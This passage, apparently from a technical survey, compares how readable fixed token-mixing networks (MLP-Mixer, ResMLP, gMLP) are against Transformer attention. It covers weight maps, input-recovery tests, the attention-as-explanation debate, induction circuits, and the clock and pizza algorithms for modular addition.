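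The maps can look like the filters in the first layer of a CNN, which are often striped edge detectors a few pixels wide, but each weight in a Mixer map applies to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A unit with positive weights on the left half and negative weights on the right half computes how much stronger a channel is on the left side of the image than on the right, rather than detecting an edge. In the first layer, that channel can still be identified because the patch embedding makes each channel a weighted sum of a patch's pixels. After the first channel-mixing MLP, channels no longer have such a simple definition, so even a clear map shows only which patches a unit uses, without showing what the channel measures in them.

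The pairs have a likely explanation. GELU lets positive numbers through and mostly blocks negative ones, so one unit can pass on a difference $z$ only when it has the right sign. A second unit with the opposite weights computes $-z$ and covers the other case. What the pair does together depends on its outgoing weights:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z, \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) + \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) \approx |z|.$$

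If the outgoing weights are opposite, the nonlinearity cancels exactly and the pair is a linear filter. If they are equal, the pair measures the size of the difference and ignores its sign. The incoming maps, which Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted, are identical in both cases, so one would also have to look at the outgoing weights to tell them apart.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, name elementwise nonlinearities such as GELU as one reason it is hard to trace a computation through an MLP's weights. It would therefore be worth checking whether most pairs in a Mixer are linear. If they are, its token mixing would be closer to a single readable matrix than its equations suggest.

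### Filters in ResMLP and gMLP

ResMLP has no hidden units between positions, so row $i$ of its mixing matrix $A$ gives the weight with which patch $i$ reads from every other patch. Touvron and colleagues plotted these rows for the 36 central patches in a 24-layer ResMLP. In the early layers, each patch reads mainly from its neighbours, and the rows look like shifted copies of one another, as they would in a convolution. In many layers, the weights also extend along the patch's row and column of the image, forming a cross. In the last seven layers, each row has one large weight for the patch itself and diffuse weights over the others.

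Touvron and colleagues also counted how many weights are smaller than 5 per cent of the largest weight in their matrix. The token-mixing matrices had considerably more of these small weights than the channel-mixing matrices, which suggests that they are simpler. However, this measure can mislead when one weight is much larger than the rest, as is roughly the case in the last seven layers. Suppose a row contains one weight of 1 and 195 weights of 0.04. All 195 count as small, but they add up to 7.8 and could together matter more than the large one.

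Touvron and colleagues also trained a 12-layer ResMLP with its mixing matrices replaced by 3 by 3 convolutions, one kernel per channel. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for the original and 56.5 per cent for a version with no token mixing. Mixing between neighbours is therefore nearly enough for a network of this size. But this doesn't show that the learned matrices in the original work as convolutions, because the convolutional network was trained separately. Testing that would require setting the original's long-range weights to zero and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

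The filters of gMLP are more regular. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu et al.) reports that the matrices in its largest image model are local and nearly the same at every position, so each amounts to a convolution with an irregularly shaped kernel. In the text models, the filters are smooth curves over the distance between tokens. Some read mainly from later tokens, some from earlier ones and some from both sides. With one weight per distance, a gMLP with 36 blocks and 128 tokens has only 36 × 255 = 9,180 mixing weights among its 102 million parameters, so a researcher could look at every one. However, the curves don't show the gate, which depends on the input.

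The survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift* compares the weights of Mixer and ResMLP and finds them "vastly different" even though the architectures are very similar. It therefore questions whether such networks learn generic visual features, and it considers their interpretability far behind. It also reports that Mixers trained on more images have more local units, so how readable the maps are may depend on the amount of training data.

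The difference between Mixer and ResMLP may be smaller than it looks. The Mixer pictures show how each input patch is weighted in a hidden unit, while the ResMLP pictures show how each is weighted in an output patch. The ResMLP pictures also plot only the absolute values of the weights, which would hide any opposite signs. A fairer comparison would be between $A$ and the product of Mixer's two token-mixing matrices, with the gates at typical values.

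Apart from the count of small weights, all of these descriptions come from people looking at plots, and none is based on a causal test.

### Which part of the image a patch's neurons respond to

Reading a token-mixing weight as "patch 5 reads from patch 9" is only informative if the token at position 9 still describes patch 9. Badger's web page *Transformer and Mixer Features* gives reason to doubt this. Badger starts from a random image $a_0$ and repeatedly changes it so that a chosen neuron's activity $z$ increases:

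$$a_{k+1} = \mathcal{J}\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(a_k + \varepsilon\,\nabla_a z(a_k)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ blurs the image slightly and $\mathcal{J}$ shifts it by a random amount. Both steps keep the result from turning into meaningless fine-grained noise. The final image approximates what the neuron responds to most strongly.

In both a Vision Transformer and a mixer, neurons in early layers responded most strongly to simple repeated patterns, and neurons in deeper layers to more complex ones. When Badger looked at a neuron at a single position, the Vision Transformer's neuron generally responded to the part of the image in its own patch, while the mixer's typically responded to the whole image or to a part somewhere else. By the fourth block, some neurons' responses did not indicate which patch they belonged to.

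Badger then tried to recover a whole image from the activity of the first 28 patches, about the top two rows. This worked to some extent for the mixer but not for the Vision Transformer. Matching the angle between activity vectors instead of the distance between them recovered some information from the rest of the image, but the Vision Transformer's reconstructions were still poor.

If this holds for Mixer-B/16, it weakens the argument for token-mixing weights that their inputs are positions, which already have a meaning. The label "top left patch" is accurate in the first layer, but a few layers later the token at that position contains information from across the image, so a large weight on it does not mean that the top left corner matters. Vision Transformers have the same problem in principle, but apparently to a lesser degree.

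The mixer was one that Melas-Kyriazi proposed independently of Tolstikhin and colleagues, and it mixes channels before patches. The image that most excites a neuron may also look nothing like the images on which the network normally uses that neuron. These pictures, like the weight maps, are evidence from inspection.

### Recovering the input from the last layer

Badger turned the idea of recovering the input into a measurement for language models. The test takes a text, records the activity of the model's last hidden layer, and then looks for an input that produces the same activity. Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them directly. Badger instead adjusts the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network. If $e$ contains the embeddings of the real text and $O(e)$ is the resulting activity, the search starts from random embeddings $e_0$ and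 takes 500 steps of the form

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - \eta\,\nabla_{e_n}\,\big\|O(e_n) - O(e)\big\|_1.$$

A generalised inverse of the embedding matrix then converts the final vectors back into tokens. The score is the normalised Hamming distance, the share of positions at which the recovered token $y_i$ differs from the real token $x_i$, ignoring padding:

$$h(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : x_i \neq y_i,\; x_i \neq \text{pad}\,\}.$$

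If 20 out of 100 tokens are wrong, for example, the distance is 0.2.

Before training, masked mixers allowed almost perfect recovery, while small Transformers allowed little or none. Badger then trained both for 12 hours on TinyStories. The larger mixers still allowed almost perfect recovery, and the Transformers improved somewhat but stayed well behind. The gap shrank considerably with ten times as many training samples. It also shrank on a larger and more varied dataset, where recovery from the mixers worsened with longer contexts.

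Badger also ran the search using only the last token's activity, which is harder because all the information about earlier tokens must have reached that position. The mixers again did much better than the Transformers, but neither allowed accurate recovery with contexts as long as 512 tokens. Mixers with a single linear map between positions passed on more information than mixers with the original two-layer MLP.

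The test shows whether gradient descent can recover the input, but a search that gets stuck would look the same as lost information. To distinguish the two, Badger measures how much the activity changes when the real embeddings receive a little noise. If the search ends with the wrong tokens but its activity differs from the target by no more than that amount, the model does treat different texts almost alike.

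Even so, retaining information doesn't make a model understandable. Badger's mixers did best before training, when their weights were random and they had not learned anything a researcher could explain. Badger notes that sufficiently wide untrained mixers nearly always allow perfect recovery, so the result is mostly about the architecture.

A layer can preserve all the information in its input without being easy to interpret. For example, a layer that turns $x_1$ and $x_2$ into $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ loses nothing, but each output depends on both inputs. A layer that outputs only $x_1$ discards $x_2$ and is easier to describe. Losing information can even help explain a model. If a researcher knows that a representation no longer contains a token, they can rule out that later layers read the token from it. They can't rule out anything this way in a mixer that retains everything.

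### Reading a head from its weights

Transformers also have fixed weights, and in simple cases researchers can work out what an attention head does from its weights without running the model. The usual formula concatenates the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block of rows per head turns the result into a sum, so each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream and researchers can study the heads separately.

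For one head, write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as a row. The four matrices of the head only ever appear in two products:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt d}, \quad W_{QK} = W_QW_K^{\top}, \qquad \text{message}_j = x_j\,W_{OV}, \quad W_{OV} = W_VW_O.$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens a head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it passes on from them. Elhage and colleagues expressed both as tables whose rows and columns are vocabulary tokens. If $E$ contains the embeddings of the vocabulary and $U$ is the matrix that turns final vectors into predictions, then (ignoring positions and normalisation) $E\,W_{QK}\,E^{\top}$ gives the first-layer attention score from each token to every other token. $E\,W_{OV}\,U$ shows which predictions become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Large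 values on the diagonal of this second table mean that the head copies tokens, because attending to "cat" makes "cat" a more likely prediction.

Each of these tables has 64 million entries for a vocabulary of 8,000. In later layers, the vectors also contain the outputs of earlier layers, so a table of words covers only part of what a head responds to. Mixer's channels present the same difficulty, since their meaning is clear only in the first layer.

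The softmax adds another complication, because each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a token's scores for three others are 2, 0 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If a fourth token with a score of 4 is added, the weight on the first falls to 0.12, although neither that token nor the one attending to it has changed. In a ResMLP, the weight between two positions is the same in both cases. A Transformer's learned weights therefore show which tokens a head tends to score highly, but we also need the input to know what it attends to.

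### Copying the previous token

Consider a layer that should give each token a copy of the token before it. With fixed mixing, this takes one matrix with ones just below the diagonal. For four tokens,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AX = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher would immediately recognise this matrix in a trained network. But the layer adds $AX$ to $X$, so token 3 becomes $x_3 + x_2$, and later layers cannot determine from the sum alone which of the two tokens came first.

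One remedy is to store each token twice, in two groups of channels, and to set the trained scale for the first group to zero so that mixing changes only the second. For example, tokens with values 5, 7 and 9 are stored as (5, 5), (7, 7) and (9, 9). Mixing adds the previous token's value to the second number in each pair, which gives (5, 5), (7, 12) and (9, 16). The next channel-mixing step can then subtract the first number from the second to recover the previous tokens' values, which are 0 (no previous token), 5 and 7.

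A Transformer needs one head to copy from the previous position. The head's output-value matrix can write the copy directly into separate channels, which avoids the problem with the sum. The head can find the previous position if the position embeddings contain pairs such as $(\cos\theta i, \sin\theta i)$, which rotate by an angle $\theta$ with each token. If the query-key matrix rotates the pair back by one step, the query at position $i$ points in the same direction as the key at position $i-1$, so the score is highest there. The same rotation works at every position, and several pairs with different values of $\theta$ make the peak sharper.

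For this task, fixed mixing is at least as easy to read as attention. The matrix fully explains how information moves, whereas recognising the attention head's rotation takes some algebra. In practice, though, most people would run the Transformer and see a bright line below the diagonal of its attention pattern. But a fixed-mixing layer for 512 tokens has to learn 511 separate weights of 1, and training could get some of them wrong, just as a Mixer has to relearn a local window at every position.

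### Induction

The comparison is different for induction, which a Transformer performs with two attention heads. The first copies the previous token into each position, as above, and the second attends to positions where the copied token matches the current one.

The two heads form one mechanism, and researchers can test this on the weights. Write $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ for the output-value matrix of the first head and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ for the query-key matrix of the second. The part of the score that comes from the copied token is

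$$x_i\;W_{QK}^{(2)}\,\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}\;x_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

If the product of the two middle matrices behaves like a large multiple of the identity on token vectors, the score is high exactly when token $j-1$ equals token $i$. Neither matrix depends on the distance between repetitions, so the same explanation holds at every distance the model's handling of positions supports.

A network with fixed mixing can also perform induction. Here is one construction. Let $x_i[v]$ be 1 if token $i$ is the word $v$ and 0 otherwise. For every distance $d$ from 1 to 511, a group of channels uses a matrix with ones $d$ places below the diagonal, so that position $i$ receives the token from position $i-d$. Two channel-mixing steps then look for a match and copy what followed it:

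$$m_{i,d} = \sum_v \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i[v] + x_{i-d}[v] - 1\big), \qquad y_i[w] = \sum_d \mathrm{ReLU}\big(m_{i,d} + x_{i-d+1}[w] - 1\big).$$

The number $m_{i,d}$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $i-d$ are the same word and 0 otherwise. In the sequence A B C A B, position 5 receives A, C, B and A from distances 1 to 4. Only the B at distance 3 matches, and the token after it is C, so $y_5[\text{C}]$ is 1.

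The construction compares every position with every earlier position. With 512 tokens, that makes

$$\sum_{d=1}^{511} (512 - d) = \frac{512 \cdot 511}{2} = 130{,}816$$

pairs, and each pair needs its own non-zero mixing weight. A standard Mixer, which has the same token-mixing weights for all channels, would also have to spread the different distances over many layers or find another arrangement.

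This is one way to do it, and nobody has shown that it is the smallest. A network might reach long distances by combining a few shorter shifts in successive layers, or it might learn a partial solution that covers only common distances.

Attention also compares all 130,816 pairs, but its query-key scores all come from the same two matrices. If the fixed-mixing weights followed the construction exactly, a researcher could summarise them as "do the same for every distance". But training learns each weight separately, so the researcher would have to check that the rule holds everywhere. The gated convolutions that Arora and colleagues trained on a similar task seemed to support only some distances, and those models at least shared each weight across positions.

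### Do attention patterns explain behaviour?

Fixed mixing gives up attention patterns, but that loss would matter less if the patterns were not good explanations. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether they are.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers with an attention layer on top of an encoder network. They reasoned that if attention weights show why a model made a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. But for a negative film review, they constructed completely different weights that left the prediction practically unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random also often made little difference to the prediction. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), some altered patterns put high weights on words irrelevant to the task and still give the same classification.

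Serrano and Smith tested attention weights by removing tokens. Removing tokens with high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes had a very large effect, according to Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 with "Attention is not not Explanation". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises their finding that the artificial attention patterns did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. Finding another pattern that gives the same output for a particular text does not show that the model could have learned to work that way in general. Kadem and Zheng also credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does. An attention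 pattern can be plausible without being faithful.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful explanation should also correctly show whether a word pushes the prediction up or down. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show this on their own. Fixed mixing weights can be negative, but their sign doesn't reliably show the direction either. A negative weight means that a layer subtracts one position's channel from another's, and the effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the result.

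More recently, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads, one at a time, and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing one head at a time can also be misleading, because when two heads do the same job, removing either has almost no effect but removing both has a large one.

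I don't think this debate favours fixed mixing. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights worked better as explanations with simple encoders that process each word separately. This is probably because other encoders mix the words before attention is applied, so the same information is available at several positions. According to Badger, mixers spread information across positions even more thoroughly than Vision Transformers do. A weight in the fifth layer of a Mixer may therefore be no better than an attention weight at showing which part of the image matters.

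Researchers could put fixed weights through the same tests. For instance, they could shuffle the entries in a row of ResMLP's matrix and see whether the predictions change. If the predictions hardly changed, the pictures of its filters would not explain much either. Researchers could also switch off each of Mixer-B/16's 4,608 token-mixing units in turn. This would take 32 times as many runs as Michel and colleagues needed for BERT, but it would still be feasible.

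### Fixed connections or visible routing

The best argument for fixed mixing weights is that a researcher can inspect all of them. A researcher who plots a head's attention on a thousand sentences can't be sure what it does on the next one. But ResMLP applies the same mixing matrices to every image. If the weight from one position to another is zero, no information passes directly from the first to the second in that layer, whatever the image.

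Mixer's token mixing is harder to read than ResMLP's because its token-mixing MLPs are nonlinear. Its 12 layers contain about 1.8 million token-mixing weights, but an exact description of how information moves on a particular image also needs the nonlinearity's gates. Each layer has one gate for each hidden unit and channel, which makes 12 × 384 × 768, or about 3.5 million numbers per image. A ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, each with a pattern of about 196 by 196 weights, or about 5.5 million numbers per image in total. For explaining a single image, Mixer is therefore not much simpler than a Vision Transformer, unless most of its gates matter little.

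Attention patterns are more useful than fixed mixing weights for explaining why a model treated one input differently from another. Kadem and Zheng describe earlier work that found heads linking verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and pronouns to the people they refer to, such as "her" to "lawyer". When these words appear in different positions, the attention weights change to match. A ResMLP's mixing matrix is the same for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car, so the network must tell them apart through the channels and the channel-mixing MLPs.

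Fixed mixing weights are probably easier to read when the task depends on position, such as copying the previous token or combining neighbouring patches. When the task depends on finding the right token, an attention pattern shows the search directly, while a network with fixed mixing has to do the search in parts that are harder to inspect.

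## How does removing attention change the algorithm a small network learns?

Addition modulo $p$ is ordinary addition that starts again at zero after $p-1$, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. A network reads two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output $c = (a+b) \bmod p$. The two numbers are always in the same places, so the network doesn't have to search for them, and Dong and colleagues' MixiT could therefore solve the task with random fixed mixing. Researchers have analyzed networks trained on this task, with and without working attention, more completely than those trained on almost any other. Both kinds reach perfect accuracy, so any difference between them lies in the algorithm.

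### Numbers as angles

The network receives each number as an arbitrary token and has to learn an embedding for it. After training, the embeddings usually lie on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found this. In a suitable pair of directions, the number $a$ sits at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. With $k = 5$, each number is 150 degrees from the one before. A trained network typically uses several circles with different frequencies at once.

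Adding two numbers modulo $p$ now means adding two angles, because angles repeat after a full turn just as the numbers repeat after $p$. But the network stores coordinates rather than angles, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer Transformer solves this problem. Their main model had 128 channels, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of all pairs modulo 113. It memorised these pairs quickly but began to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

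According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Adding up the scores from several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out, because the waves all peak there and mostly cancel elsewhere. Later work calls this the clock algorithm.

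For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with $k = 1$, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, so the embeddings are $(0.5, -0.866)$ and $(0, 1)$. The identities give a cosine of $0.5 \cdot 0 - (-0.866) \cdot 1 = 0.866$ and a sine of $-0.866 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. The point $(0.866, 0.5)$ is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. If a head's weight on $b$ varies with $\cos wa$ and the value it reads from $b$ contains $\cos wb$, its output contains $\cos wa \cos wb$.

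The evidence for the clock came from weights, activations and interventions. The main model used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five functions $\cos w(a+b-c)$ explained 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved performance.

### The pizza algorithm

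In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when attention cannot multiply its inputs together. They replaced the attention pattern with a matrix of ones, so each position receives the sum of both tokens' values. This is about the simplest mixing possible, since the mixing weights are fixed rather than learned.

Up to a factor of two, the sum is the average of the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle:

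$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average points in the direction of half the desired angle, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle solves both problems, since two opposite directions become the same direction when doubled. The network can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and a pair of ReLU neurons with opposite incoming weights can compute an absolute value. The score for answer $c$ is then approximately

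$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm after the slices it divides the disc into.

For 10 + 3, the average of $(0.5, -0.866)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.25, 0.067)$, which is at 15 degrees and only 0.26 from the centre. Writing $(x, y)$ for this point, the simple circuit that Zhong and colleagues give as an example computes

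$$|x| - |y| = 0.183, \qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2} = 0.095.$$

These are the coordinates of a point at about 27 degrees. The nearest number is 1, at 30 degrees, so the answer is correct, but its score of 0.206 is only slightly higher than the 0.183 for 0. Real networks use more neurons and get a better approximation. The sum 6 + 7 also gives 1, but its two points are neighbours and their average is 0.97 from the centre, so the correct answer gets a much higher score.

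Averaging fails completely for opposite points. Modulo 12, the sums 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have the answers 0 and 2, but both averages are exactly $(0, 0)$, so no later layer can recover the difference from this circle. An odd $p$ has no exactly opposite points, but some pairs are close to opposite. With $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the points for two numbers 29 apart have an average only 0.027 from the centre.

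The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with double the frequency of the main ones. Two numbers that are opposite on a main circle share the same point on the circle with double its frequency. For 9 and 3, the doubled angles are both 180 degrees, so the average is $(-1, 0)$. Reversing its sign gives $(1, 0)$, the position of 0 on the original circle. For 10 and 4, the same steps give 60 degrees, the position of 2.

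### A dial between constant and ordinary attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs modulo 59. They used two measures to tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the score responds differently to $a$ and $b$. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between $a$ and $b$, as in the pizza, and higher otherwise. The table shows their two main examples.

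| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three largest circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. With only its largest circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed at the distances where the pizza formula predicts failure.

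The gradient result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that begins by adding the two embeddings must respond to both in the same way, apart from a small effect of the residual connection, whatever it computes afterwards. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two circular embeddings contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. Much of the pizza algorithm therefore follows from constant attention and circular embeddings, and the network mainly has to learn those embeddings and the correction.

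To go gradually from one design to the other, they mixed the ordinary attention pattern $A$ with the matrix of ones, $J$:

$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)J.$$

With 128 channels, networks with a low $\alpha$ learned the pizza algorithm and those with a high $\alpha$ learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Some networks near the transition may combine the two, using different circles for each. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to learn the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number. With 1,024 channels, they obtained the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention, though only after several tries. A network with attention therefore won't necessarily use it to multiply.

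These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. Among the Transformers that learned the task, 34 per cent of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So even on this task, most of the trained networks followed neither of the two algorithms as described.

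### Writing down the weights of an MLP

An MLP can also multiply if its activation function squares its input, because $(x+y)^2$ contains the product $2xy$. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down weights that solve the task without training. The network has no attention. It receives both numbers side by side, and its hidden neuron $i$ computes

$$z_i = \big(\cos(w_i a + \varphi_i) + \cos(w_i b + \psi_i)\big)^2,$$

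with random phases $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_i$. The weight from this neuron to answer $c$ is $\cos(w_i c + \varphi_i + \psi_i)$.

Expanding the square gives several terms, one of which is $\cos(w_i(a+b) + \varphi_i + \psi_i)$. Multiplying that by the output weight gives

$$\tfrac12\cos w_i(a+b-c) + \tfrac12\cos\big(w_i(a+b+c) + 2\varphi_i + 2\psi_i\big).$$

The phases cancel in the first half, so it adds up across all neurons and peaks at the correct answer. Every other term still contains random phases, so these terms average out when there are enough neurons. The formula explains what each neuron does and why the network needs many of them for each frequency.

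Gromov also trained such networks and found periodic weights whose output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as the formula requires. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the solution to sums of more than two numbers and found similar weights in trained networks.

The formula is less exact for ReLU networks. Gromov's weights also work with ReLU, but they need a wider network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU MLPs learn input weights shaped like square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth cosines. In networks built by hand, square-wave weights were more accurate with ReLU at every width tested, and cosine weights were more accurate with a squaring activation. A formula that fits one MLP can therefore miss part of what a very similar MLP does.

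### Explaining the nonlinearity

Knowing an MLP's inputs and outputs does not explain how it computes one from the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of Nanda and colleagues and of Zhong and colleagues, who had checked what the MLP does by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues also consider Gromov's evidence from trained networks insufficient, but they overlook Gromov's finding about the phases.

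Yip and colleagues proposed a stricter test based on compact proofs. If researchers understand an MLP, they should be able to use its weights to prove a limit on its error for all inputs without trying every one. Trying every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights, and Yip and colleagues aimed for time proportional to their sum.

They chose the constant-attention Transformer. With the attention pattern fixed, the network reduces to a linear map, one layer of ReLU neurons and another linear map. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase $\varphi_i$. Its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase, and the phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues recognised the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral:

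$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \frac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, and its weights determine the width. Apart from the distance factor, the right-hand side is the score the network needs, so the integral explains how a layer of ReLU neurons doubles the angle.

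Using this account, Yip and colleagues proved, within their time limit, error bounds smaller than the quantity being approximated. A random or empty explanation would not have produced such bounds, but they don't by themselves prove that the network gets every sum right. Yip and colleagues analysed one main model in detail and confirmed the pattern in 150 others. They also concluded that the circles with doubled frequency help the network handle nearly opposite points, whereas Zhong and colleagues had thought these circles mattered little by the end of training.

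### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and the algorithm MLPs learn are all versions of one algorithm. They describe this shared algorithm using the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders for several divisors. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

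A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can approximate this kind of division. A neuron of a given frequency is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and the correct sum is the number consistent with all of them.

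Few frequencies are needed for this. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Four frequencies are enough for $p = 59$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for MLPs and for both kinds of Transformer. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in their MLPs with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of training settings.

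In experiments, MLPs with trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer used only a handful of the available frequencies, as Transformers do. Earlier MLPs had used every frequency, but these results show that the lack of attention wasn't the cause. The architectures still differed in deeper networks, where simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough to describe every layer of an MLP, but later Transformer layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

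Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail one leaves out. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clocks and pizzas could compute the same features differently. Their result helps researchers know what to look for in a new network, but predicting the sums for which a network's answers will be least confident still requires knowing whether the score depends on distance.

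In a second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and say that ordinary and constant attention produce practically the same representation, and that the clock does not arise naturally. They looked at the inputs to all MLP neurons of one frequency together. Under both kinds of attention, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed the disc produced by adding the embeddings. This also held for a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published.

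They then compared several hundred networks of each architecture by the pairs $(a, b)$ that activated each neuron most. The table shows the distance between the resulting distributions, where 0 means they are identical.

| Networks compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 |
| MLP with added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 |
| MLP with added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 |
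| MLP with added embeddings and MLP with embeddings side by side | 0.29 |

The largest difference in the table is between two networks without attention. One places the embeddings side by side, as Gromov did with his inputs. This keeps the two numbers separate, and the points form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed that this change made MLPs behave very differently. By the table's measure, how a network combines its two inputs matters more than whether it has attention.

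The two kinds of Transformer still differ, however. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient measure, the distance between them was 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call a very strong difference, though some individual networks were impossible to tell apart. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary Transformers that responded to $a+b$ directly, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. The most plausible reading is that ordinary attention does some multiplication, but less than the clock account implies, and that the amount varies with the training setup. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90 per cent with very little.

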